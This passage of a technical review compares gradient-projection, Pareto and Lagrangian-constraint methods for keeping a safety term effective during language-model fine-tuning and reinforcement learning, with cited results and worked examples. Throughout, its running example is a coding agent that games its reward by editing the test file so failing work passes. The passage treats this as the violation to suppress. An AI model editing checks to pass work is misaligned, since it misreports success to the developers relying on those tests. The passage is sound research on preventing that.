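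But step length doesn't explain the paper's reinforcement-learning results. Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A single policy trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one. Without PCGrad, a shared policy learned fewer than half the tasks in either set. Separate policies for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. A variant that changed the gradient's length as PCGrad does, but not its direction, did much worse than the full method.

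Success on Meta-World is weak evidence that projection would preserve safe behaviour, because a single policy can learn both to reach for an object and to press a button with a robot arm. When the reward favours the act that the safety term penalizes, no policy can do best on both the reward and the safety term.

A run with a task reward, a violation penalty and a KL penalty has three gradients. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* that with three or more tasks, removing one conflict can create another. PCGrad's final update can therefore still oppose one of the original gradients, and which one depends on the random order of the projections. Their method, GradOPS, removes from each conflicting gradient the part that is a linear combination of the other gradients. The resulting update opposes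 none of the original gradients, whatever the order.

Projection also leaves the source of the conflict in place. *Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) counted conflicts throughout supervised training on pairs of image-classification tasks. In ordinary joint training, 12.6% of gradient pairs had a cosine below −0.01. PCGrad reduced the number of such pairs by only 3.7%, and CAGrad, another method that alters gradients, did not reduce it. *Recon* then gave each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflict, about 1.4% of the shared parameters, and retrained the network. This removed 67% to 80% of the conflicts.

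Projection changes the step, but the next batch produces the conflict again. A developer who turns projection off partway through a run should therefore expect the reward gradient to oppose the safety term again. Separate layers don't solve this for a coding agent, because the reward and the penalty are both computed on the same responses from the same policy.

### SafeGrad: fine-tuning on data with harmful examples

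The strongest evidence that projecting the task gradient can preserve safety comes from supervised fine-tuning. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that fine-tunes its chat model on a customer's data, some of which teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. The company also has a small set of safety examples. At every step, SafeGrad computes one gradient from the customer's data and one from the safety examples. If they conflict, it projects the customer's gradient, then adds the safety gradient at full strength.

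The safety loss is a KL divergence between the original and new models' response probabilities, measured only on harmful prompts. A KL divergence over all prompts would rise whenever the model changed its behaviour, so projecting the task gradient against it would also block much useful learning.

Conflict between the two gradients grew with the share of harmful examples in the customer's data:

| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
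|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 customer examples and 100 safety examples. They then gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts. The harmful score is the percentage of its responses that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

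| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, 25% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.0% |
| Lisa: alternate between task and safety data | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr: mix in safety examples | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.3% |
| BESA: tie safe behaviour to a hidden trigger | 5.0% | 22.5% | 92.6% |
| PTST: add a safety prompt only after training | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.5% |
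| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.9% |

With 5% harmful data, mixing in safety examples, as SafeInstr does, worked as well as SafeGrad. With 25%, the harmful scores of SafeInstr and Lisa rose steadily during fine-tuning while SafeGrad's stayed low, so an early check would have made the two weaker methods look safer than they turned out to be. SafeGrad also did well on other models, with harmful scores of 2.9% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 5.8% on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged over the five harmful shares tested, from 5% to 25%.

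It is less clear how much of this is due to projection. When 20% of the data was harmful, SafeGrad scored 4.4% with the KL loss but 11.7% with an ordinary supervised loss on refusals, so the choice of loss accounts for part of the gain. SafeInstr scored 32.7% at the same share, but projection is not the only difference between the two methods. Safety examples made up only about a tenth of SafeInstr's training data, whereas SafeGrad added a full safety gradient at every step. The paper does not test a plain sum with the same KL loss and weight, which would isolate the effect of projection.

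The cosines are also inconclusive. With 25% harmful data, the cosine was −0.05, so a plain sum with equal weights damages the safety term only if the task gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. That could well happen early on, while the KL gradient is small. The results did not depend much on the weight of the safety gradient. Raising it from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score from 4.4% to 3.4% at best and reduced task accuracy by about one point. Such a small effect would be expected if projection was already blocking most of the damage, but also if the safety loss was easy to keep low.

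Reinforcement learning on a hackable task is harder in at least one respect. The model could classify film reviews without learning from the harmful examples, so blocking their influence barely reduced accuracy. But when an agent can pass a test only by editing it, the blocked part of the gradient is the part that raises the reward. The policy also produces its own training data, so whatever the projection fails to block changes the next batch.

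### Reinforcement-learning methods that project the safety gradient

Two recent reinforcement-learning methods use projection for a different problem. They train a model to be safer, and they project the safety gradient to try to keep this training from damaging the model's general abilities.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduce NSPO, which protects a model's responses to ordinary text. A layer of the model multiplies its inputs K by a matrix of weights W. If an update Δ to the weights satisfies ΔK = 0, then

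(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's outputs for those inputs do not change. Such updates form the null space of K. Niu and colleagues collect the inputs that 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code produce at each layer. They find the directions in which these inputs have almost no component and keep only the part of the safety gradient that lies along them.

NSPO trained eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, using a safety classifier for the reward. The share of harmful requests in HarmBench that succeeded fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen. Most scores for general ability changed by less than one point, though Llama's score for following instructions fell by about three points.

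An ablation compared NSPO with GRPO. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safer but reduced their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. Here the reference model was less safe than the policy, so the penalty pulled the policy toward less safe behavior. NSPO, which has no KL penalty, came closest to keeping both the safety gain and the general abilities. But protecting more ordinary text restricted safety training more. As the number of protected examples rose from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined.

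A developer could reverse the roles by collecting layer inputs from prompts that the model handles safely, then projecting the reward gradient into their null space. If the projections are exact, ΔK = 0 holds for any sum of such updates, so the protection would not depend on small steps or wear off over a long run. But it would cover only the collected inputs, and Niu and colleagues did not test this reversed method.

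Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, protect reasoning with the formula derived above. Their method trains reasoning models with GRPO on a mixture of harmful, reasoning and harmless prompts. Whenever the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, it projects the safety gradient. The paper also calculates how much of the safety gradient survives:

|g_S′|² = |g_S|² / (1 + γ)

The conflict ratio γ is the squared length of the part of the reasoning gradient that directly opposes the safety gradient, divided by the squared length of the part perpendicular to the safety gradient. When the two gradients conflict, γ equals cos²θ / (1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between them.

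| Cosine | Conflict ratio γ | Share of the safety gradient's squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0025 | 99.75% |
| −0.45 | 0.25 | 80% |
| −0.90 | 4.3 | 19% |
| −0.99 | 49 | 2% |

Sun and colleagues warn that strong conflict between the gradients can shrink the safety gradient so much that it hinders safety training. When a coding agent can pass the tests for a bug only by editing the test file, the reward and the penalty are directly opposed, so projecting the safety gradient would remove the penalty where cheating increases the reward most.

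The paper's remedy is to sample more reasoning prompts than it needs, compute how strongly each one's gradient opposes the safety gradient, and keep those with the least conflict. This preserves more of the safety gradient, but the policy then trains less on the reasoning problems that compete most with safety. Anyone reproducing the method will also need to check the update, because the paper's equations add the reasoning gradient to the projected safety gradient, but its pseudocode omits the reasoning gradient.

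On a seven-billion-parameter model, removing the step that preserves reasoning lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, from 93.1% to 90.6%. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 33.7% to 32.5%, a difference of only two of its 166 problems. A safety score that also covers the model's reasoning fell from 78.0 to 68.7. This drop in safety is surprising because projection can only shorten the safety gradient. The choice of prompts may explain the drop better than projection does.

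Sun and colleagues say the loss of reasoning ability is eliminated, but the model still scored below the 39.8% it had reached on LiveCodeBench before any safety training. Most of the drop seems to have come from the supervised stage, since a model trained only with that stage scored 34.9%. Reinforcement learning lasted up to 160 steps for models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 500 steps for a 671-billion-parameter model. These runs are short, and because they test how well reasoning survives safety training, they don't show whether a model would stay safe when trained on a task reward.

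### Noisy batches can undo the projection

All these formulas treat the gradients as exact, but a training program estimates them from a batch. Hsieh and colleagues show that projecting against a very noisy gradient is almost the same as not projecting at all. They consider a main objective that must be protected and an auxiliary one whose gradient is projected. If noise dominates the main gradient, it points in a nearly random direction. In a model with p parameters, removing the part of the auxiliary gradient along a random direction takes away, on average, only 1/p of it. The update therefore becomes

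g_main + λ(1 − 1/p) · g_aux

which is a weighted sum with almost the same coefficient. For a billion parameters, the projection removes one billionth.

Moderate noise weakens projection too. In the earlier case, where the error is three times as long as the true safety gradient, the squared length of the measured gradient is ten times too large. The projection formula divides by that squared length, so if the error is unrelated to the reward gradient, projection removes only a tenth of the real conflict. In the example with g_R = (1, 0) and g_S = (−0.5, 1), projecting the reward gradient would improve the safety term by 0.80 on average, compared with 1.25 for projection with exact gradients and 0.75 for the plain sum.

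The remedy of Hsieh and colleagues, called Bloop, is to project against a moving average of the main gradient:

ḡ ← (1 − ρ) · ḡ + ρ · g_batch

Only the projection uses this average, while the update still uses the current batch's gradient. With ρ = 0.01, the value in most of their experiments, the average draws mainly on the last hundred or so batches. If the batches' errors are independent and the true gradient barely changes, averaging divides the length of the noise by about 14. In the example, the projection would then remove about 96% of the conflict, and the safety term would improve by 1.23.

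The experiments were all supervised and covered image classification, language modelling and translation. In all of them, PCGrad behaved almost exactly like a weighted sum, as expected from the derivation. Bloop usually reached a better trade-off between the two objectives, but in one experiment on two image datasets it did no better than the other methods. Bloop's results also depended on ρ. When Hsieh and colleagues trained a language model with ρ at 0.9, the average was as noisy as a single batch and Bloop behaved like a weighted sum. At 0.001, the average was out of date and both objectives suffered. In their convergence theorem, they accordingly set ρ somewhat larger than the learning rate.

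A developer using Bloop to protect safety would make the safety term the main objective and project the reward gradient. Bloop projects at every step, even when the gradients agree, so the reward would neither harm nor help the safety term.

Extending these results to policy gradients is an inference. The inference is strongest when the two gradients come from separate prompts, as in SAVeR², because their errors are then largely independent. Policy gradients are often very noisy, especially when the violations that produce the safety gradient are rare.

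The calculation changes when the reward and the penalty score the same attempts. In the earlier group where only the test edit passes, the two gradients, including their noise, point in exactly opposite directions, so projection removes the whole reward gradient. Projection may block reward hacking well in the groups where it appears. But it can't stop hacking from increasing through parameters shared with other prompts, because a batch without violations gives no safety gradient to project against.

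A moving average would supply a direction for those batches, but the direction could be out of date. The policy and the attempts it produces change during reinforcement learning, so a safety gradient from a hundred steps earlier may no longer point away from the current form of cheating. No one appears to have tested Bloop on a language-model policy with a safety term.

### What fails over a long run

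Projection fully protects the safety term only when steps are vanishingly small, because the safety loss is curved. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from a safe parameter setting. A projected step of length s moves at a right angle to the line back to that setting, but it still adds s² to the squared distance. After 10,000 steps of length 0.01, the squared distance has grown by 1, even though no step opposed the safety gradient. Adding the safety gradient to the update pulls the parameters back and can limit this drift, so there is reason to keep the safety term alongside the projection.

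Sun and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind for reasoning. If the objective's curvature is at most L, the total loss of reasoning performance is no more than

(L/2) · Σ η_t² |update_t|²

where η_t is the learning rate at step t and the sum runs over all steps. Each step's contribution is small, but the contributions add up. With a constant learning rate and updates of similar length, the bound for 5,000 steps is ten times the bound for 500. It is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be far smaller, and reducing the learning rate over time slows its growth. The proof also assumes exact gradients.

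The projection also gives little protection when the safety loss is already near its minimum, because the safety gradient is then close to zero. SafeGrad's KL loss, like any KL penalty, has no gradient at the start of a run, so the first task update passes through unchanged. A refusal loss has almost the same problem once the model refuses every safety example with near certainty. Although the projection depends only on the safety gradient's direction, noise determines that direction when the gradient is tiny, so the projection begins to work only after some damage has made the gradient larger.

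The safety examples should include cases that the model barely handles safely. If the examples are all easy, the safety loss can stay low while behaviour on harder prompts gets worse. The SafeGrad experiments do not rule this out, because the safety examples and the harmful test prompts came from versions of the same dataset.

#### When the optimizer changes the projected step

Training programs usually pass the projected gradient to Adam, whose rescaling can leave the step no longer perpendicular to the safety gradient. In the example, the projected reward gradient is (0.8, 0.4). If recent gradients have been four times as large for the second parameter as for the first, Adam shrinks the second entry fourfold relative to the first, and the step points along (0.8, 0.1). The dot product of this vector with the safety gradient is −0.3. Without projection it would be −0.5, so more than half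 of the conflict has returned.

Other scalings would make the step improve the safety term, so Adam does not always harm it. *SafeGrad* reports a cosine of exactly zero after projection, but this was for the gradient before the optimizer, AdamW, acted on it. Adam also averages gradients from recent steps, each of which was perpendicular to the safety gradient from its own step but not necessarily to the current one.

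*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) derives a limit on this leakage for the different problem of compressing a model to a fixed budget. The limit is proportional to how unevenly Adam scales the parameters, so it is zero if Adam scales them all equally. The method then corrects any remaining error by moving the model back onto the budget after each step. This correction is always possible because a formula defines the budget exactly, but no such formula exists for safe behaviour.

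A developer can measure the leakage instead. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to stop refusing harmless requests and projects the training gradient away from the directions associated with refusing harmful ones. To check the projection, it computes the fraction of the step's length that lies along those directions after AdamW rescales the step, and compares it with the fraction for an unprojected step. If the two fractions are similar, AdamW has cancelled the projection.

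A simple alternative is to let the optimizer compute the reward step first, then remove the part of that step that lies along the safety gradient. The remaining reward step would be perpendicular to the measured safety gradient, however Adam had scaled or averaged it. This follows from the geometry, but none of the studies of safety methods described here tests this approach, and noise and curvature would still limit the protection.

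## Set the trade-off with weights, Pareto methods or constraints

Projection protects a gradient at each step, but it doesn't let the developer choose the final balance between task reward and safety. The developer can choose that balance by setting the weight in a weighted sum, or by setting a limit on violations and letting training search for the weight. Pareto methods compute the weights from the gradients at every step, so they don't account for how much safety matters unless the developer adds a preference.

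### What a weighted sum can reach

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on both objectives and better on one. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, call these policies the Pareto set and their scores the Pareto front. On a plot of task reward against violation rate, the front is the edge of what is achievable.

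In the running example, honest repair earns an average reward of 0.4 with no violations, and editing the test file every time earns 1 with a violation rate of 100%. An agent that edits the file in a fraction p of attempts earns 0.4 + 0.6p on average, so the Pareto front is a straight line between those two points.

The same averaging works for any pair of policies. If one earns reward R₁ at violation rate C₁ and another earns R₂ at C₂, using the first with probability w and the second otherwise gives an expected reward of wR₁ + (1 − w)R₂ and a violation rate of wC₁ + (1 − w)C₂. Every point on the line between two achievable points is therefore achievable, so the set of expected returns is convex. At any point on the edge of a convex set, a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it. For a point on the Pareto front, the slope of that line gives a λ at which the point maximizes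 R − λC. A weighted sum can therefore, in principle, reach every trade-off on the front.

However, other points may tie with the one the developer wants. On the agent's straight front, every violation rate scores the same at λ = 0.6, and any other λ makes one of the extremes score best, so no weight selects only a rate of 2%. A KL penalty removes the ties by curving the front. In the earlier log-odds model, the log-odds then settle at z₀ + (Δ − λ)/β. With Δ = 1, β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 1%, a λ of 0.93 gives 2% violations, 0.54 gives 50% and 0.25 gives 95%.

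A network of limited size need not behave like the set of all mixtures. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their response probabilities, and a network that can represent two policies may be unable to represent a mixture of them. Suppose it can represent only three policies:

| Policy | Task reward | Violation rate | R − λC at λ = 0.61 | R − λC at λ = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
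| Honest | 0.4 | 0% | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Edits half the time | 0.6 | 50% | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Always edits | 1.0 | 100% | 0.390 | 0.410 |

The policy that edits half the time is Pareto optimal, but no value of λ makes it the optimum, because it scores higher than honest work only if λ is below 0.4 and higher than constant editing only if λ is above 0.8. Lowering λ from 0.61 to 0.59 switches the optimum from no violations to a violation in every attempt. If neighbouring values of λ give very different violation rates in trial runs, the developer may have found such a gap in the Pareto front, and a finer search over weights will not fill it.

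Tchebycheff scalarization, an alternative described by Lin and colleagues, can reach these points. It minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. If the ideal is a reward of 1 with no violations and both weights are equal, the largest shortfalls of the three policies are 0.6, 0.5 and 1, so the method selects the middle one. The maximum has a kink wherever two shortfalls are equal, which slows gradient training. Lin and colleagues replace it with a smooth function, μ log Σ exp(shortfall/μ), which exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.69μ for two objectives. Their paper is about optimization in general, so the method would still need to be tested on a safety term in reinforcement learning.

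### MGDA: equal progress on both objectives

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) needs no weights from the developer. At each step, it computes the shortest weighted average of the gradients and uses that as the update. For a reward gradient and a safety gradient, the average is

u = α · g_R + (1 − α) · g_S, with α between 0 and 1

To find the shortest u, set the derivative of |u|² with respect to α to zero:

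2u · (g_R − g_S) = 0

This gives u · g_R = u · g_S, so a small step along u improves both objectives by the same amount. Solving for α gives

α = g_S · (g_S − g_R) / |g_R − g_S|²

For g_R = (1, 0) and g_S = (−0.5, 1), the numerator is 1.75 and the denominator 3.25, so α is about 0.54 and u is about (0.31, 0.46). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.31. The direction is that of a weighted sum with λ = 0.46/0.54, or about 0.86. (If the gradients agree and one is much shorter, α can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. MGDA then uses the shorter gradient alone.)

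Equal progress can protect a safety term from a long reward gradient. If g_R grows to (10, 0), a plain sum makes the safety term worse by 3.75. MGDA's update becomes (0.09, 0.94), mostly a safety step, and both objectives improve by 0.90. But a short safety gradient also holds back the reward. With g_R = (1, 0) and a safety gradient a hundredth as long as in the first example, progress on both objectives falls from 0.31 to about 0.0001. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the equal-progress property for any number of objectives and treats it as a defect, because an objective already near its best can stall the others.

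If training starts at the reference model, MGDA with a KL penalty never updates the parameters, because the penalty's gradient is zero there and so the shortest average of the gradients is also zero. With the k2 loss, the gradient is zero for every single response, so sampling noise does not move them either. A penalty on violations also stops the update in any batch without a violation. A developer who uses MGDA needs an explicit rule for these cases, such as following the reward gradient whenever the safety gradient is zero.

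MGDA also stops at any Pareto stationary point, however unsafe. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) points out that any point where two gradients are directly opposed is Pareto stationary. The gradients in the log-odds model with a penalty are always opposed, so a policy that violates in 60% of attempts when the developer turns MGDA on stays at 60%, just as it would if PCGrad projected both gradients. This policy is Pareto optimal because fewer violations would mean less reward, but Pareto optimality doesn't determine whether a 60% violation rate is acceptable.

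### CAGrad: between MGDA and the average gradient

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, designed CAGrad to give control over the endpoint. It starts from the average gradient g₀ and considers all updates d within a set distance of it:

maximize the smaller of d · g_R and d · g_S, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|

The update is the average gradient at c = 0, and its direction approaches MGDA's as c grows without limit. The table applies this to the example gradients, whose average is (0.25, 0.5).

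| Method | Update | Progress on reward | Progress on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient (c = 0) | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.1 | (0.31, 0.50) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.46, 0.69) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With only two parameters, CAGrad at c = 0.5 already moves in the same direction as MGDA but takes a longer step. The methods differ more in where they stop. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss if c is below 1 and the step size is small enough. For c of 1 or more, they prove only that it stops at Pareto stationary points.

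When the two gradients are directly opposed, CAGrad with c below 1 takes the step (1 − c)g₀, which follows the average gradient g₀ but more slowly. In the log-odds model, it therefore ends where a weighted sum would. CAGrad can smooth the path to that endpoint, but it cannot make up for a penalty that is too small. Liu and colleagues note that the method can also be centred on the gradient of another objective the user chooses, so a developer could use g_R + λg_S with a λ that favours safety.

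On a toy problem with two parameters and steep valleys, plain gradient descent got stuck from two of five starting points, while MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad all reached the Pareto set. MGDA and PCGrad stopped at different points depending on where they started. This matters more for safety than for tasks of equal importance, because one end of the Pareto front may be unacceptable.

### Pareto methods on language models

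GAPO, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues, changes MGDA by dividing each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest average. Each objective then improves in proportion to its original gradient length raised to the same power. This prevents a short gradient from stalling the run, but it gives a long gradient more influence than it has under MGDA. If the reward gradient is ten times as long as the safety gradient, reward improves ten times as fast as safety for p = 1 and a hundred times as fast for p = 2. The division also amplifies noise when the safety gradient is tiny and consists mostly of noise.

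The reinforcement-learning experiments started from a supervised fine-tuned Mistral model with seven billion parameters. Separate models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. The baselines included Safe RLHF, which adjusts a multiplier to keep a harm score under a limit, and Fast RL, which updates the two rewards' weights during training. The table gives results on 8,210 test prompts.

| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
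|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Training on helpfulness alone made the model much less safe, and training on harmlessness alone made it refuse most prompts. GAPO gave the best balance, though about one response in six was still harmful. The scores come from the same models that supplied the rewards, so they could overstate the gains. GAPO with p = 1 also did better than Safe RLHF in a separate GPT-4o evaluation on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harm.

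The method's guarantee of progress on both objectives is weaker in practice because Li and colleagues computed the weights from gradients in the last layer only, to save memory. A weighting that improves both objectives in that layer can still damage safety through the other layers.

Li and colleagues also tested P-GAPO, which scales each gradient to the same length and then applies the developer's weights. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it beat a weighted sum of the rewards in most cases. When one objective had a weight of 0.8, the weighted sum did slightly better. A developer who puts safety far ahead of helpfulness is closer to the second case.

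*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method that avoids separate gradients by combining each response's advantages, which are one number per objective. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then finds the weighted average closest to zero. The result is the smallest of the remaining values, so it is zero if any advantage was zero or negative.

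If a developer applied this formula to each attempt by the coding agent, an honest pass with a task advantage of 1 and a safety advantage of 0.38 would get 0.38. A test edit with advantages of 1 and −2.65 would get zero, and so would an honest failure. Training would never directly reinforce an edit that the safety score penalizes, but it would not directly discourage it either, so edits would become rarer only as honest passes became more common. On a bug that the agent cannot fix honestly, no attempt would have two positive advantages, so the policy would learn nothing.

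He and Maghsudi tested PAMA in reinforcement learning with three pairs of rewards: sentiment and length on GPT-2 (125 million parameters), humour and length on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), and harmlessness and length on LLaMA-2 (seven billion). The baselines were a fixed weighted sum and MGDA-UB, an approximation of MGDA that needs less computation. PAMA optimized both rewards more effectively than either baseline in the training curves, which average eight trials for the smallest model. On LLaMA-2, PAMA's harmlessness score rose steadily while the baselines' scores fluctuated. On GPT-2 XL, MGDA-UB's scores fell on both rewards.

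These are mild tests of safety, because a response can usually become longer without becoming harmful. A poorly chosen fixed weight could also account for part of the lead. The main practical argument for PAMA is that it needs less computation. He and Maghsudi estimate that combining ten objectives' gradients in a ten-billion-parameter model takes about 10¹² operations, compared with ten for PAMA. With one reward and one safety term, however, MGDA needs only two gradients and three dot products, so computation is a weaker reason to avoid it. PAMA's convergence theorem guarantees only a Pareto stationary point, so it does not limit how unsafe the final policy can be.

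### Does a weighted sum do just as well?

Several studies of multi-task learning suggest that the simplest method is hard to beat. Kurin and colleagues compared an unweighted sum of the losses with special optimizers such as MGDA and PCGrad on three supervised image datasets and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which PCGrad had done well. None of the optimizers consistently beat the sum when it was trained with standard techniques such as early stopping, dropout and a penalty on large parameters.

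In their reinforcement-learning runs, Kurin and colleagues normalized the rewards, enlarged the store of past experience and penalized large parameters in the policy network. With these changes, the unweighted sum matched PCGrad on the ten-task set, and no optimizer was significantly better on the fifty-task set. They think earlier work underrated the sum because that work did not normalize rewards. On fifty tasks, a run with the sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week.

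Kurin and colleagues suggest that special optimizers help by preventing overfitting. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the summed loss could still fall, much like early stopping. If so, a method that optimizes the reward less thoroughly may also preserve more safe behaviour, so a fair safety comparison requires equal task reward.

A weighted sum performs better when its weights are tuned. Kurin and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Xin and colleagues, who argued that tuned weights can match special optimizers. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) reviews this debate and adds supervised experiments on three vision datasets. The table shows the average percentage loss of performance compared with a separate model for each task, so negative numbers are improvements.

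| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Best of 20 weightings | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
| MGDA | 5.57 | 22.88 | 0.11 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 |
| Best special optimizer on that dataset | 0.63 | −0.92 | −6.35 |
| AutoScale, best variant | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.85 |

The best weighting came first on all three datasets, but the unweighted sum did much worse. Taking the best of 20 runs also favours the weighted sum. A single run on NuScenes, a driving dataset, took 156 hours. AutoScale uses the first fifth of one run to estimate good weights, then keeps them fixed. It relies on a finding by Yang and colleagues, who compared many weightings and found that the better ones tended to give the tasks gradients of similar length. The cosine between gradients did not help in choosing weights, because changing a task's weight does not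 change the angle between its gradient and the others.

This evidence justifies trying a tuned weighted sum before a special optimizer, but it does not justify AutoScale's rule for setting λ. Equal gradient lengths helped average performance, and in an average, a gain on one task can offset a loss on another. A developer usually wants a safety term to keep violations below a certain level, regardless of any gain in task reward.

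### A limit instead of a weight

A constraint states that level directly:

maximize R subject to C ≤ d

Here R is the expected task reward, C the violation rate and d the limit. The Lagrangian method turns this into a weighted sum, R − λ(C − d), in which λ is a multiplier that training adjusts. After each policy update, the program measures C and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is the multiplier's step size. The developer no longer has to know the reward gap in advance, because λ keeps rising until violations stop paying.

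λ can take a long time to grow large enough to discourage violations. Suppose it starts at zero, violations increase the net reward until λ reaches 1, and the violation rate stays at 10% against a limit of 2%. Each update then adds 0.08η to λ, so reaching 1 takes 13 updates at η = 1 and 1,250 at η = 0.01.

#### Lag and oscillation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier λ is a running sum of how far past violations exceeded the limit, which control engineers call an integral controller. Such a controller responds late and then overshoots. When violations fall to the limit, λ still reflects the earlier excess, so it pushes them well below the limit. λ then declines until violations again gain the agent more reward than the penalty removes.

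The log-odds model shows how large these swings can be. Suppose a violation earns 1 extra reward, there is no KL penalty, the violation rate C starts at 1%, and the multiplier λ changes by η(C − 0.02) per unit of time. λ stays at zero until C reaches 2%. After that, both oscillate indefinitely, with λ moving between 0 and 2.

| η | Highest violation rate | Lowest violation rate | Average over a cycle |
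|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 0.04% | 2% |

The average is exactly 2% in both cases because the multiplier returns to the same value after each cycle, so the excesses and shortfalls must cancel. A run can meet its limit on average even if nearly every attempt is a violation during one stage, and the final checkpoint could come from that stage. Developers should check the limit on the checkpoint they plan to release, using new attempts.

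A KL penalty damps the cycle. With β = 0.1, λ settles at 0.93, the same value that gave 2% violations in the weighted sum. Combining an adaptive λ with a KL penalty can therefore hold an intermediate violation rate without a search over weights. It cannot fill a gap in a limited network's Pareto front, where a small change in λ would still switch the best policy from one extreme to the other.

Another remedy is PID control, which adds two terms to the accumulated excess when setting λ, one proportional to the current excess over the violation limit and one for how fast that excess is changing. With a proportional gain of 10, a violation rate of 10% against a limit of 2% immediately raises λ by 0.8. Sampling noise limits how strong the two added terms can be. At a true rate of 2%, the rate measured in a batch of 128 attempts has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so a term that reacts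 to changes between batches would react mostly to noise.

Zhang and colleagues criticize PID control for depending heavily on hand-tuned gains. Their method, based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), estimates and corrects for drift in the policy's cost that the multiplier does not cause. It also moves the target gradually from the current cost to the limit, so λ does not jump at the start. On the OmniSafe benchmarks, they report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost. These are best cases from tests of general safe reinforcement learning, and a language model that rarely violates the constraint would give the controller a much noisier signal.

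#### Multipliers that fall too far or rise too high

A multiplier falls whenever the policy's violation rate is below the limit, even if the policy is safe only because of the penalty. With no violations, a 2% limit and η = 1, λ loses 0.02 per update and drops from 1 to zero in 50 updates. Violations then earn more reward than safe behavior again, though they may take many steps to reappear. A developer who can estimate this reward gap can keep λ from falling below the estimate, but this sacrifices some task reward.

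This decay may explain why Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness in the GAPO comparison, from 1.78 to 1.83. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to meeting the limit, so the multiplier quickly shrank. If so, the problem lies more in the chosen limit than in the algorithm, which isn't designed to make the model safer than the limit requires.

If no policy can meet the limit, λ rises forever. Suppose the detector flags 3% of honest attempts and the limit is 2%. Even a perfectly honest agent breaks the limit, and at η = 1, λ grows by 0.01 per update, reaching 10 after 1,000 updates. By then the penalty may outweigh the task reward, and the agent may learn to do as little as possible. Loosening the limit brings λ down only gradually. If the new limit is 5%, λ falls by 0.02 per update and takes 450 updates to get from 10 back to 1.

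A cap on λ prevents this build-up, but once λ reaches the cap, the method becomes a fixed penalty. The cap must therefore exceed the reward gap by enough to allow for violations the detector misses. If λ stays at the cap while the measured violation rate remains above the limit, the developer should check the detector, the limit and the cap before training further.

#### What settled multipliers look like

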